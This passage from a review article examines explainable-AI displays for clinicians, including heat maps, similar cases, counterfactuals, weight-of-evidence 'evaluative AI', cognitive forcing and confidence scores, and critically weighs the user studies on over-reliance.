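So the clinicians were paying attention to the explanations, and did not benefit merely from being shown one. It is less clear how they responded to the nonsense explanations. Some may have believed them and moved away from a good dose, while others may have recognised them as nonsense and stopped trusting a sound recommendation. The benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so doctors who reasonably became less confident could also have lowered it.

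### Where a heat map points

An image has no named inputs like lactate, so attribution methods score its regions or pixels instead and draw the scores as a heat map. The simplest method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time, reruns the model and records how far the output drops. A more common one is Grad-CAM, which appears in 20 of the 51 studies reviewed by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

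Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image model, which holds a set of coarse grids. Each grid *Aₖ* records where in the image the model found some pattern it had learned. Grad-CAM calculates a weight *αₖ* for how strongly the score for a diagnosis depends on that grid, then combines them:

heat at a point = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ at that point)

The software stretches the result over the original image and colours it.

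A heat map might show a radiologist a red patch over the lower left lung. The patch shows which area raised the model's score for pneumonia, but not what the model responded to there. It could look the same for infected tissue, an old scar or the edge of a medical device. If the model locates a real abnormality but misclassifies it, the patch can also make the wrong diagnosis look right.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. Clinicians saw some predictions from standard models and others from deliberately biased ones. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each viewed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged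 whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* found that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate this loss. The clinicians also had the patients' symptoms, so they could use more than the image to spot a bad prediction. These were written cases with no patient at risk. Clinicians might take more care on a ward, though they would also have less time.

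Heat maps have added little even when nobody has tampered with the model. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant. When the heat map led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The experiment's own paper, *Evaluating Clinical Utility of AI and Explanation to Grade Glioma*, points out that the explanations included no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could have helped doctors recognise a wrong prediction.

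One hope for explanations was that a faulty one would make people look harder. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in a simulated intensive care unit, where physicians assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They received AI recommendations, some of which were unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite the same experiment as showing that how useful physicians said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced them.

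The Milan mammography study is still the main evidence that heat maps reduce over-reliance. Its readers followed altered advice about half as often when they saw heat maps, but there were only six of them. A mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions found that heat maps did not reduce over-reliance, with or without added numerical attributes. Ud Din and colleagues left the larger experiment out of their main analysis because people had designed its explanations by hand. That arguably makes the result more worrying, since the failure can't be blamed on an algorithm highlighting the wrong place.

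To show what a model has found, some developers have it report clinical features, such as anatomical landmarks. Ud Din and colleagues call these concept-based explanations. In prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated heat-map methods poorly, mainly because the maps located lesions inaccurately. In a separate study, seven clinicians reported better understanding and scoring with concepts. Both groups were tiny and the experiments differed, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

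### Similar cases

A dashboard can also show the confirmed diagnoses of past patients who resemble the current one. To find these patients, the system turns each case into a list of numbers, often taken from inside the prediction model, and retrieves the stored cases whose numbers are closest to the current patient's. For the invented patient, it might show three earlier patients with high lactate, low blood pressure and a normal temperature, two of whom turned out to have the condition.

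Physicians reason from earlier patients all the time, so they need little training to read a display of similar cases. They can open each case and look for differences. If one of three similar patients had a seizure on the day of the blood test and turned out to be healthy, the physician may think of an explanation that the model missed.

The display doesn't show how the system decided that these patients were similar. It can match two chest X-rays because they show the same disease or because they came from the same machine. If the model has no data on seizures, it can't favour patients who had one. Three cases are also far too few to estimate a probability, though users may be tempted to read two out of three as 67%.

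Similar cases do not necessarily explain a prediction, because a system can retrieve them for a model that never used them. In other designs, such as prototype networks, the examples are part of the calculation. These networks classify an image by comparing its parts with typical examples learned in training. Influence functions estimate which training cases contributed most to a given prediction. All three techniques show past cases on the screen, so a user could easily mistake one technique for another.

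In Ud Din and colleagues' review, the best-known evidence for showing similar cases comes from a "frictional" design, meaning one that makes the user do some of the work, which Cabitza and colleagues published in 2024. The system gave readers similar cases to consider before deciding, instead of an overlay that justified the AI's decision. The sixteen readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a significant gain that was largest among specialists. The review also reports that the design did not make readers complacent.

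That is about two more correct answers per hundred. The neurosurgeons gained 5.2 points from a plain AI prediction, though on a different task with a different model. A display that improves accuracy by only two points could still be the safer choice if readers keep catching the AI's errors. That is the more interesting claim, but establishing it would take more than sixteen readers.

### Counterfactuals and what-if sliders

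A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. Suppose the hospital recommends treatment when the estimate is 50% or more. The software looks for an imaginary patient *x′*, as close as possible to the real patient *x*, who falls below that line:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.50

The physician might then read, "With a lactate of 3.1 instead of 4.0 mmol/L, the estimate would have been 49%."

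SHAP scores can't show what the model would estimate if a patient's lactate were normal. Subtracting lactate's 28 points from 60% gives 32%, but this isn't that estimate, because the 28 points are an average over the different orders in which inputs can be added. In the table above, hiding lactate while keeping the other two inputs lowers the output to 26%. A counterfactual avoids the problem by running the model on the patient's data with the lactate value changed.

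With a what-if slider, the physician chooses the change herself. If she thinks the seizure accounts for the extra lactate, she can drag the reading down to 1.5 and watch the estimate fall to, say, 25%. She then knows how much of the 60% depends on a reading she distrusts. This is probably the most direct way for her to use her own knowledge.

She still has to be careful with the 25%. The slider changes lactate and holds everything else fixed, but in a real patient blood pressure and lactate often change together. The altered patient may therefore be unlike anyone in the training data, and the model will still produce an estimate. The 25% also doesn't show what would happen if treatment lowered the patient's lactate, because the model has learned only which readings go with which outcomes.

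The smallest change suggested by an automatic counterfactual may also be absurd. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that advises people to lower their diabetes risk by becoming 30 years younger or changing their gender. Developers can forbid such changes, but several reasonable ones usually remain, and the choice between them affects what the user notices. A physician who reads only about lactate may not realise that a slightly higher blood pressure would also have brought the estimate below the threshold. As Miller objects, these counterfactuals also give her no reason to wait.

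For images, a second AI model generates the counterfactual. It redraws a chest X-ray so that the classifier would classify it as healthy, and the user compares the two pictures. People find this easier than interpreting coloured patches, but the healthy version is artificial, and some of the differences may be unrelated to disease.

Clinicians who have seen both feature scores and counterfactuals often want the scores first and counterfactuals on request. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals, eight of whom wanted to combine explanation types. Most interviewees thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient, but wanted counterfactuals available when a prediction seemed uncertain. One would add counterfactuals "if it isn't immediately convincing".

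That arrangement saves time, but physicians would open the more probing tool when they already doubted the model, and over-reliance happens mostly when they don't. The tools also take some skill to use. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, note that users of a dashboard with several kinds of explanation have to work out which view answers their clinical question. People without training in machine learning may end up just looking at the charts.

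### A dashboard that tells users what to do

Bhattacharya and colleagues built their diabetes dashboard around "directive" explanations, which are meant to guide users towards the outcome they want. The dashboard estimates a person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes with a model trained on records from five Slovenian primary care institutions. The model was right for 91% of test cases.

The display combines most of the methods above. It shows each factor's SHAP score as a percentage, next to the recommended range for that factor. Scores are red for factors that raise the risk and green for those that lower it. The display includes only factors a patient can change, such as waist size and physical activity, and leaves out age and gender. Other panels compare the patient with other patients, recommend actions and let users explore how changes would affect the risk.

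After an early study with 11 healthcare experts, the team tested a working version with 45 experts and 51 patients. Participants preferred the panels that compared a patient's values with those of other patients, finding them more informative than the SHAP scores or the counterfactual recommendations. They often combined several panels when deciding what to recommend.

Leaving out age makes the advice more practical but the explanation less complete. If a 75-year-old's estimated risk is high mostly because of her age, the chart will still show her a list of habits, but their contributions will no longer add up to that risk. She could reasonably conclude that her waist size is the main problem.

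The recommendations also go beyond what the model has learned. People with larger waists more often have diabetes, but that association alone does not establish how much one person's risk would fall if she lost weight. Doctors may have good evidence from elsewhere that losing weight helps, and that evidence, rather than the slider, would justify the advice.

Colour and labels also persuade users to some extent. The dashboard labels a risk "high" above 75%, "moderate" from 50% to 75% and "low" below 50%, and shows the exact percentage only when the user hovers over the chart. A person with a 49% risk therefore sees a green "low". The healthcare workers who helped plan the dashboard wanted it to show patients how critical their condition was, so that they would follow advice more faithfully. This is persuasion too, although it may be a worthwhile goal in preventive care.

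### Heat maps against examples in 51 imaging studies

Ud Din and colleagues examined which kinds of explanation help clinicians most. They found 37 studies of attribution and 11 of example-based methods, which in their grouping include similar cases, prototypes and counterfactuals. They conclude that attribution mainly improves clinicians' perceptions, while example-based methods show more promise for improving decisions and reducing automation bias.

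Only eight of the 51 studies had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' criteria. As the review describes them, they were:

| Explanation | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images, compared with two heat-map methods | 118 people | Counterfactuals rated higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction |
| Heat maps on brain MRI | 35 neurosurgeons | No significant gain over the AI's prediction alone |
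| Heat maps on chest X-rays | 97 clinicians | High ratings in a survey |
| Tumour location maps for breast cancer | 28 clinicians | Less accurate than with the simplest AI display |
| Anatomical concepts in fetal ultrasound | 46 clinicians | Segmentation explanations useful in 72.4% of cases |
| Heat maps in a working emergency department | 45 physicians | Diagnoses did not change |
| Heat maps and syndrome-specific explanations on facial photographs | 31 clinical geneticists | High satisfaction |
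| Six kinds of AI output in eye care | 27 ophthalmologists | Many overestimated how well they understood |

The evidence against heat maps is fairly good. In studies that measured decisions, including one in routine care, heat maps either had no effect on decisions or made them worse, and their high ratings come from surveys.

The evidence for example-based explanations is much weaker than the reviewers suggest. The strongest study, a 2022 counterfactual experiment by Mertes and colleagues, had 118 participants who were not clinicians. The reviewers call them "non-expert", and the cited article's title describes explanations "for medical non-experts". Yet the reviewers include them in a total of 861 clinicians, which would otherwise be 743, even though the review was supposed to cover only studies in which healthcare professionals judged the explanations. The experiment also measured understanding,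 trust and satisfaction, so it can't show that counterfactuals improve anyone's diagnoses.

Excluding that study, none of the remaining seven tests whether similar cases or counterfactuals change clinicians' decisions. The claim about automation bias rests mostly on two small experiments by Cabitza's group. One tested the frictional design with 16 readers. The other had ten readers and used a "judicial" protocol that presents arguments for and against a diagnosis. Of the six studies in the review that explicitly tested safety, only these two had positive results.

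The reviewers' sorting also slightly favors example-based explanations. In one experiment with six clinicians, prototypes and scores for clinical attributes made them more confident in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The reviewers classify prototype networks as example-based, but their discussion uses this result as evidence against attribution. They also discuss a finding that ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, but that figure covers every explanation format the clinicians saw. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* shows that those formats were SHAP, a decision-tree method and a Bayesian network (a model built from explicit probabilities linking its variables), so the figure isn't evidence against feature scores in particular.

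Examples may still be better. Comparing a patient with earlier ones takes more thought than glancing at a red patch, and Ud Din and colleagues suggest that this effort protects readers. But the frictional design changed both the kind of explanation and the reader's task, because readers used the cases to form their own answer instead of checking the AI's. The change in task may have contributed as much to the improvement as the cases did. An experiment could separate the two by showing some readers similar cases before they decide and showing others the same cases as a defence of the AI's answer.

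## Showing evidence for each option, and withholding or delaying the AI's answer

If a physician opens a patient's record and sees "60%, start treatment", she has an answer to accept or reject before she has formed her own. Some designers avoid this by showing her the evidence about every option and leaving the choice to her. Others keep the recommendation but show it only after she has made her own decision, waited or asked for it.

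### How evaluative AI works

Evaluative AI is Miller's alternative to recommending an answer and then justifying it. The user proposes a hypothesis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. Miller illustrates this with a mock-up of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that lets the user choose from seven diagnoses.

The tool first shortens the list, for example by highlighting every diagnosis that is nearly as probable as the most likely one, without showing the probabilities. In the mock-up this leaves melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun-damaged skin). If the doctor chooses to examine basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can examine the other diagnoses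 in the same way, compare any two, and add what she knows about the patient before making the diagnosis herself.

Miller based these steps on research into how experts decide. Klein and colleagues found that people first use intuition to narrow a problem to a few likely answers and then look for evidence on each. Miller doesn't want software to suppress that intuition. He cites a 2003 study of gastroenterology in which intuition produced better diagnoses than systematic hypothesis testing.

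Shortening the list is also risky, because a busy doctor will probably examine only the highlighted diagnoses, and leaving out the right one could mislead her about as badly as a wrong recommendation would. Miller also admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He hopes they won't, because users control what they look at.

### Adding up the evidence

To sort findings into "for" and "against", the software needs a measure of how strongly each one supports a diagnosis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much more likely a finding is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

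woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) ÷ P(x | not h) ]

Here h is the hypothesis and x is the finding. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding is equally common whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the hospital switches to a simple model that works like this and gives the same 60% for the invented patient. The hypothesis is that the patient has the condition, and the percentages below are made up.

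| Finding | Patients with the condition who have it | Patients without the condition who have it | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 60% | 15% | 4 | +1.4 |
| Low blood pressure | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | +0.9 |
| Normal temperature | 42% | 70% | 0.6 | −0.5 |

Bayes' rule turns the weights into a probability. The average risk is 20%, so the odds before anyone looks at the findings are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each weight adds to the logarithm of the odds:

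log(new odds) = log(0.25) + 1.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 = log(0.25) + 1.8

The new odds are about 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%.

Because the weights are added together, the physician can also remove one. Le and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by a factor that reflects how much the user thinks the finding matters. In their example, a clinician looks at a skin image in which dense hair has a high weight. She knows that hair is irrelevant, so she gives it a factor of zero. The physician whose patient had a seizure can do the same with lactate, which leaves a total of +0.4 and lowers the estimate from 60% to 27%. With SHAP scores, subtracting lactate's points would not have given her a usable answer.

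The sum is valid only if the findings are independent both among patients with the condition and among patients without it, and often they aren't. Low blood pressure and high lactate tend to occur together in very sick patients, whatever their illness. If, among patients with high lactate, blood pressure is low in 60% of those with the condition and 40% of those without it, then low blood pressure multiplies the odds by 1.5 rather than 2.5. The correct estimate is 47%, below the hospital's 50% threshold for treatment. A dashboard that counts both findings in full would show the physician two strong reasons to treat, even though the second mostly repeats the first.

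With two options, the evidence for "no condition" is the same list as the evidence for the condition, with the signs reversed. Showing both lists adds no information, but it presents a normal temperature as a reason to wait rather than as a minor point against treating. With three or more options, the lists can differ a lot, since one finding may support two diagnoses and count against the rest. The weights are logarithms, which most clinicians don't think in, so Le and colleagues follow earlier researchers in sorting them into seven grades, from decisive evidence against to decisive evidence in favour.

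### An experiment with house prices

Le and colleagues tested this kind of display on 302 people recruited online. Each person judged whether the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, were low, medium or high, using six features such as location, age and quality of construction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them. Its confidence was high for three of those six.

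One group saw the model's recommended price and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weight of evidence but not the price it supported. The third group saw the weight of evidence for each of the three prices and no recommendation. Two of the groups never saw the AI's answer, so their over-reliance is how often they chose the same wrong price as the AI.

For each house, participants divided 100% between the three prices. Le and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's confidence in an answer and how the answer turned out (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

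Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 on that house if they are right and 0.81 if they are wrong, so lower scores are better.

| Measure | Recommendation with its evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer only, answer hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
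| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the AI's answer but showing its evidence lowered agreement with the AI by 23 percentage points when it was right and 20 points when it was wrong, compared with the recommendation group. Like persuasion, this changed how often people agreed with the AI without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Showing evidence for all three prices worked better. Agreement with right answers was only 7 points lower than in the recommendation group, while agreement with wrong answers was 21 points lower. The Brier score was also significantly better than in either of the other groups. Le and colleagues had predicted that this display would save time, but it neither saved nor added any.

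All three groups still had poor Brier scores, averaging worse than 0.25. Anyone could have scored 0.25 by putting 50% on each chosen answer, whatever the houses cost. The score also combines accuracy with confidence, so the last group may have chosen the right answer more often, been less confident in their wrong answers, or both.

A model that is wrong half the time also makes any display that reduces agreement look better than it is. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether any display was better than no help. All three prices were equally common in the data, so the model's answer was the one with the largest total weight. People who saw evidence for every price could therefore find the AI's answer by comparing the lists, which may be partly why they still agreed with three-quarters of the AI's right answers.

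In a second experiment, 95 new participants did the same task and wrote down their reasons. People who saw evidence for all three prices used it more often than people in the other groups, who tended to rely on the features of the house and their own knowledge. They also noticed when the model's evidence didn't clearly favour one price. One participant wrote of a house that "both medium or low could be viable", which a recommendation of "medium" would have concealed.

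For another house, every piece of evidence supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high. A list of evidence that all favors one option works like a recommendation, and removing the recommendation itself doesn't improve the model. The model also treated the six features as independent, although well-built houses presumably tend to have better kitchens. Double-counting related features can make the evidence look more one-sided than it is.

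The team has also built a medical version, a web tool much like Miller's mock-up, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024). The user uploads a skin image and picks one of seven diagnoses. The tool then marks features of the image that support or oppose that diagnosis, and shows each one beside five training images that share it. In the best-performing version, a model restricted to eight such features classified 140 test images about as well as the full image model did, so breaking an image into pieces of evidence need not make the model less accurate. But some of the features are only numbered, and a dermatologist would have to work out from the examples what "Feature 3" is. The paper tested the model but did not test whether the tool helps doctors.

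### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing is a less drastic change that keeps the recommendation but adds a step to make users think before they see or accept it. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on 199 online participants. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate.

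Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. With cognitive forcing, participants either chose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, waited 30 seconds for it while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

On meals the AI got wrong, forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% when people had to find the main source of carbohydrate, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time, so even with forcing, a wrong suggestion was considerably worse than no suggestion.

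Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. With it, they found the right ingredient in 57% of all meals, compared with 56% when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%, apparently because forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's suggestions even when they were right.

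The evidence is mixed for the study's best-known conclusion, that people dislike the designs that protect them. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the designs and their wish to use them were not significantly lower. Participants who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that picks its dashboard based on clinicians' preferences could therefore pick a dangerous one.

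Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy thinking hard get more of the complete task right on meals where the AI was wrong (11% versus 2%), while those who enjoy it less showed no significant gain. On the easier question of which ingredient to replace, both groups improved by similar amounts. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, but the study split 199 people across so many designs that it could easily have missed a difference.

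Miller thinks cognitive forcing improves on the usual interface but doesn't go far enough. After a pause, the AI still recommends an answer and defends it, like Bluster, one of his two imaginary advisers.

### Radiologists who decide before seeing the AI

Professionals may respond differently, since they already have their own way of reaching a decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each read 40 dog X-rays and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's flags and confidence scores along with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could then revise their diagnosis.

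After seeing the AI's answer, the eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 5% of the time. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had decided first.

To test whether this caution was justified, Fogliato and colleagues looked at the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, because the reference answers for those findings were more reliable.

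| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown with the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist decides first | 94% | 66% |

Deciding first therefore made the radiologists slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. Over all findings, their accuracy was 91% when they saw the AI's answer from the start and 90% when they decided first. The AI alone was 94% accurate.

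Those overall figures are less impressive than they look, because only 7% of the findings were actually present. A radiologist who marked everything as absent would have been right 93% of the time. The share of real findings missed is more informative, and it was similar in all three cases: 16% with the AI shown from the start, 17% when radiologists decided first and 18% for the AI alone. The radiologists' main weakness was marking findings that weren't there.

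The extra step took no extra time on average. Both groups spent about 190 seconds on each image, though individual radiologists varied enormously. But those who decided first felt that the AI slowed them down, which makes sense because they were asked to return to images they had already finished. They rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. They also found it useful for 17% of images rather than 36%, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

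The radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start also seem to have taken its disagreement more seriously. When they marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had decided first. These percentages are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for second opinions. Still, they suggest that delaying the AI's answer has a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. A physician who has already decided may dismiss the AI's disagreement when it should prompt her to consult a colleague.

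The experiment had 19 radiologists, so it could easily have missed small effects, and it used a lenient threshold for statistical significance. The radiologists saw a single X-ray of each dog and no medical history, so they had less information to weigh against the AI's answer than they would have at work.

A second look might be more useful if the AI's explanation addressed the user's own answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI that explained its choice of exercise by contrasting it with the choice a person was likely to make, as predicted by a second model trained on earlier people's decisions. In one version, participants decided first and the explanation used their actual answer instead. Among 628 people, those given contrastive explanations later made better decisions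 on their own than those given ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate while they had the AI. The explanation still supports the AI's own recommendation, so it could persuade a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. But unlike a red flag beside an X-ray, it gives her a reason to reconsider.

### Opposed arguments from the same system

In the "judicial" protocol, the user acts as a judge. She sees a case for each of two diagnoses, rather than a recommendation, and has to choose between them. *How to Explain in XAI?* (Fregosi, 2025) calls these cases "perorative" explanations, meaning that they are intended to argue persuasively for one side and need not be factual.

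That is an important difference from evaluative AI, where weighing the evidence for and against each diagnosis can show that one is far more likely. Two equally skilled advocates can make diagnoses with probabilities of 95% and 5% seem almost equally likely, which is the false balance that Blastland and Spiegelhalter warn against in their rules. The protocol relies on clinicians to recognize the weaker argument, so it should work best for those who know the most.

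The published results fit that expectation. *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) tested the protocol on eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists, who examined 18 difficult X-rays for vertebral fractures. (Ud Din and colleagues' review mentions a judicial experiment with ten readers, which is either another study or a miscount.) The clinicians first recorded a diagnosis on their own, then saw two heat maps, one showing evidence for a fracture and one showing evidence against, and could revise their answer. The paper reports an overall increase in accuracy of 0.24. Experienced readers improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced ones benefited less, perhaps because two conflicting heat maps were a lot to process.

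Everyone in the vertebrae study read every X-ray twice. No group did the second reading without the heat maps or with an ordinary recommendation, so the improvement may have come partly from reading the X-rays again. Readers also became more confident, which is good only if they were right more often.

Fregosi has designed an experiment that would make the missing comparison. At least 50 clinicians and medical students would each diagnose ten written cases, five with a single recommendation and five with opposed arguments. Some participants would get both arguments from one system and others from two rival systems, because people may find it more natural for two advisers to disagree than for one to contradict itself. Fregosi expects the single recommendation to produce more accurate diagnoses, but she hopes the judicial protocol will make clinicians feel more responsible for their decisions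 and more confident in them.

However, the design will provide little evidence about over-reliance, because the single recommendation is right in 80% of cases and each participant gets just one wrong recommendation. The opposed arguments also always include the correct diagnosis. A real system's two best guesses will sometimes both be wrong, and the clinician would then be weighing two incorrect diagnoses.

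### Whether clinicians look for evidence against their own ideas

How well evaluative AI works depends on which evidence the clinician chooses to examine. If she suspects sepsis, she can ask what counts against it, or she can look for one finding that confirms it and move on. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. Left to themselves, the clinicians mostly used AI chatbots to look up facts and confirm what they already thought, often scanning a long answer for a single supporting cue.

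The clinicians engaged more critically when the researchers presented the AI as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note, and when they laid out its reasoning visually so that clinicians could inspect and compare its parts at a glance. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language and interfaces with information nested several layers deep. This is a problem for evaluative AI, which relies on probabilities and hides the evidence for each diagnosis until the user selects it. A table with all the likely diagnoses side by side would probably suit them better than a menu. The researchers observed 12 people and did not measure whether deeper engagement led to better diagnoses.

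Clinicians may not change their decisions even when an AI lists relevant evidence for its predictions. The system in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (2020) explained its predictions by listing the evidence behind them, and in most cases it included most of the findings that clinicians considered significant. In a test with clinicians, the explanation changed their assessments, but not their decisions or their trust in the model. Most found it clear but very wordy. They liked the top level of the explanation and found the third level too complicated. These clinicians were very experienced and already trusted the predictions, so they had less to gain from an explanation than a trainee might.

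Together, the experiments with clinicians provide much weaker evidence than the one on house prices. None of those described here compares showing evidence for every option with giving an ordinary recommendation, on real medical decisions, while counting how often clinicians accept right and wrong answers. For now, the best evidence for Miller's proposal is the experiment in which members of the public estimated house prices in Iowa.

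### When to keep the recommendation

Comparing options takes time that some decisions don't allow. People spent about a minute and a half on each house with the house-price display, which had 18 weights (six features for each of three prices). A skin tool with eight features and seven diagnoses has 56 weights. A physician treating a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing needs to know what to do next, and a dashboard that first asked her for a hypothesis would be hard to defend. Miller doesn't propose this approach for such cases.

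For less urgent decisions, much depends on how good the AI is. The house-price results allow a rough estimate of when a recommendation becomes the better choice. Compared with people who saw a recommendation, people who saw evidence for all three prices rejected 6.6 percentage points more of the AI's right answers and 20.6 points more of its wrong ones. Assume, generously, that everyone who rejected a wrong answer went on to choose the right one. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, showing all the evidence leads to more correct decisions only when

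20.6 × (1 − a) > 6.6 × a

which means when the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. In the experiment it was right 50% of the time. With an AI that is right for 90 patients in every 100, the evidence display would lose about six correct decisions and gain at most two.

This is only an estimate, because people may treat a better AI differently, and clinicians may not behave like people guessing house prices. But the cognitive forcing experiment fits the pattern. Its AI was right 75% of the time, and the accuracy people gained when it was wrong roughly equalled what they lost when it was right. Any design that makes people rely less on an AI will make them less accurate if the AI is good enough, unless the design also helps them see which answers to reject.

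Whether an AI is better than its user depends on the user. EMJ's *Experts Outperform AI in Real-World Skin Cancer Detection* describes a comparison of three AI systems with 652 physicians on 1,117 skin lesions, including rare and atypical ones. The AI could outperform less experienced clinicians but could not match expert dermatologists. The same recommendation might therefore improve a family doctor's decision but worsen a specialist's. Rahdari and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 92 physicians planned the management of patients with or without GPT-4, a language model. Physicians with GPT-4 did better and took longer than those without it, but their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone. If a physician with an AI does no better than the AI alone, withholding its advice seems unlikely to help the patient.

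A model that is right for 90% of all patients may also be right for far fewer of those with an unusual illness, and a hospital keeps a physician in charge partly to protect those patients. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Six unnecessary blood tests may be worth doing to catch two cancers that would otherwise be missed, but a count of correct decisions ignores this difference in harm. And if physicians always see the AI's answer first, trainees may never learn to decide without it. Fregosi lists this loss of skill among her reasons for abandoning the single recommendation.

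A dashboard can recommend a single diagnosis for some patients and present several to compare for others. Miller's suggestion to highlight only the diagnoses that are close to the most likely one implies this compromise. If the model puts one diagnosis at 95%, nothing else will be close, and the list is effectively a recommendation. If the top three are at 35%, 33% and 25%, the physician sees all three, so she spends her time comparing evidence for the patients where the comparison is most likely to matter.

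Fogliato and colleagues suggest a safeguard for the opposite situation, in which the AI is confident and the radiologist disagrees. She would see the AI's answer from the start, but if she rejected a confident answer about a critical finding, she would have to write down her reasons or get a second radiologist's opinion. This would take extra time only when she and the AI disagree about something serious, though a tired radiologist could learn that agreeing is quicker. It would not help the patient when she and the AI make the same mistake. Both compromises also need the model to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and the model in Le and colleagues' study was confident and wrong on three of the twelve houses.

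## Showing confidence, error rates and known limits

Three kinds of statement next to the invented patient's estimate could help the physician judge how far to trust it. The first gives the model's confidence about this patient, such as "The estimated risk is 60%." The second shows how well similar estimates have matched outcomes, such as "Of the last 400 patients with estimates near 60%, 236 had the condition." The third identifies where the model is likely to fail, such as "The model has no data on seizures."

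A model can assign high confidence to the kind of case it gets wrong. The skin-lesion display used in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) makes this visible by showing a reliability score next to the melanoma score. The reliability score measures how similar the image is to the model's training data. One image had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11, which means the model made a near-certain prediction about an image unlike those it was trained on.

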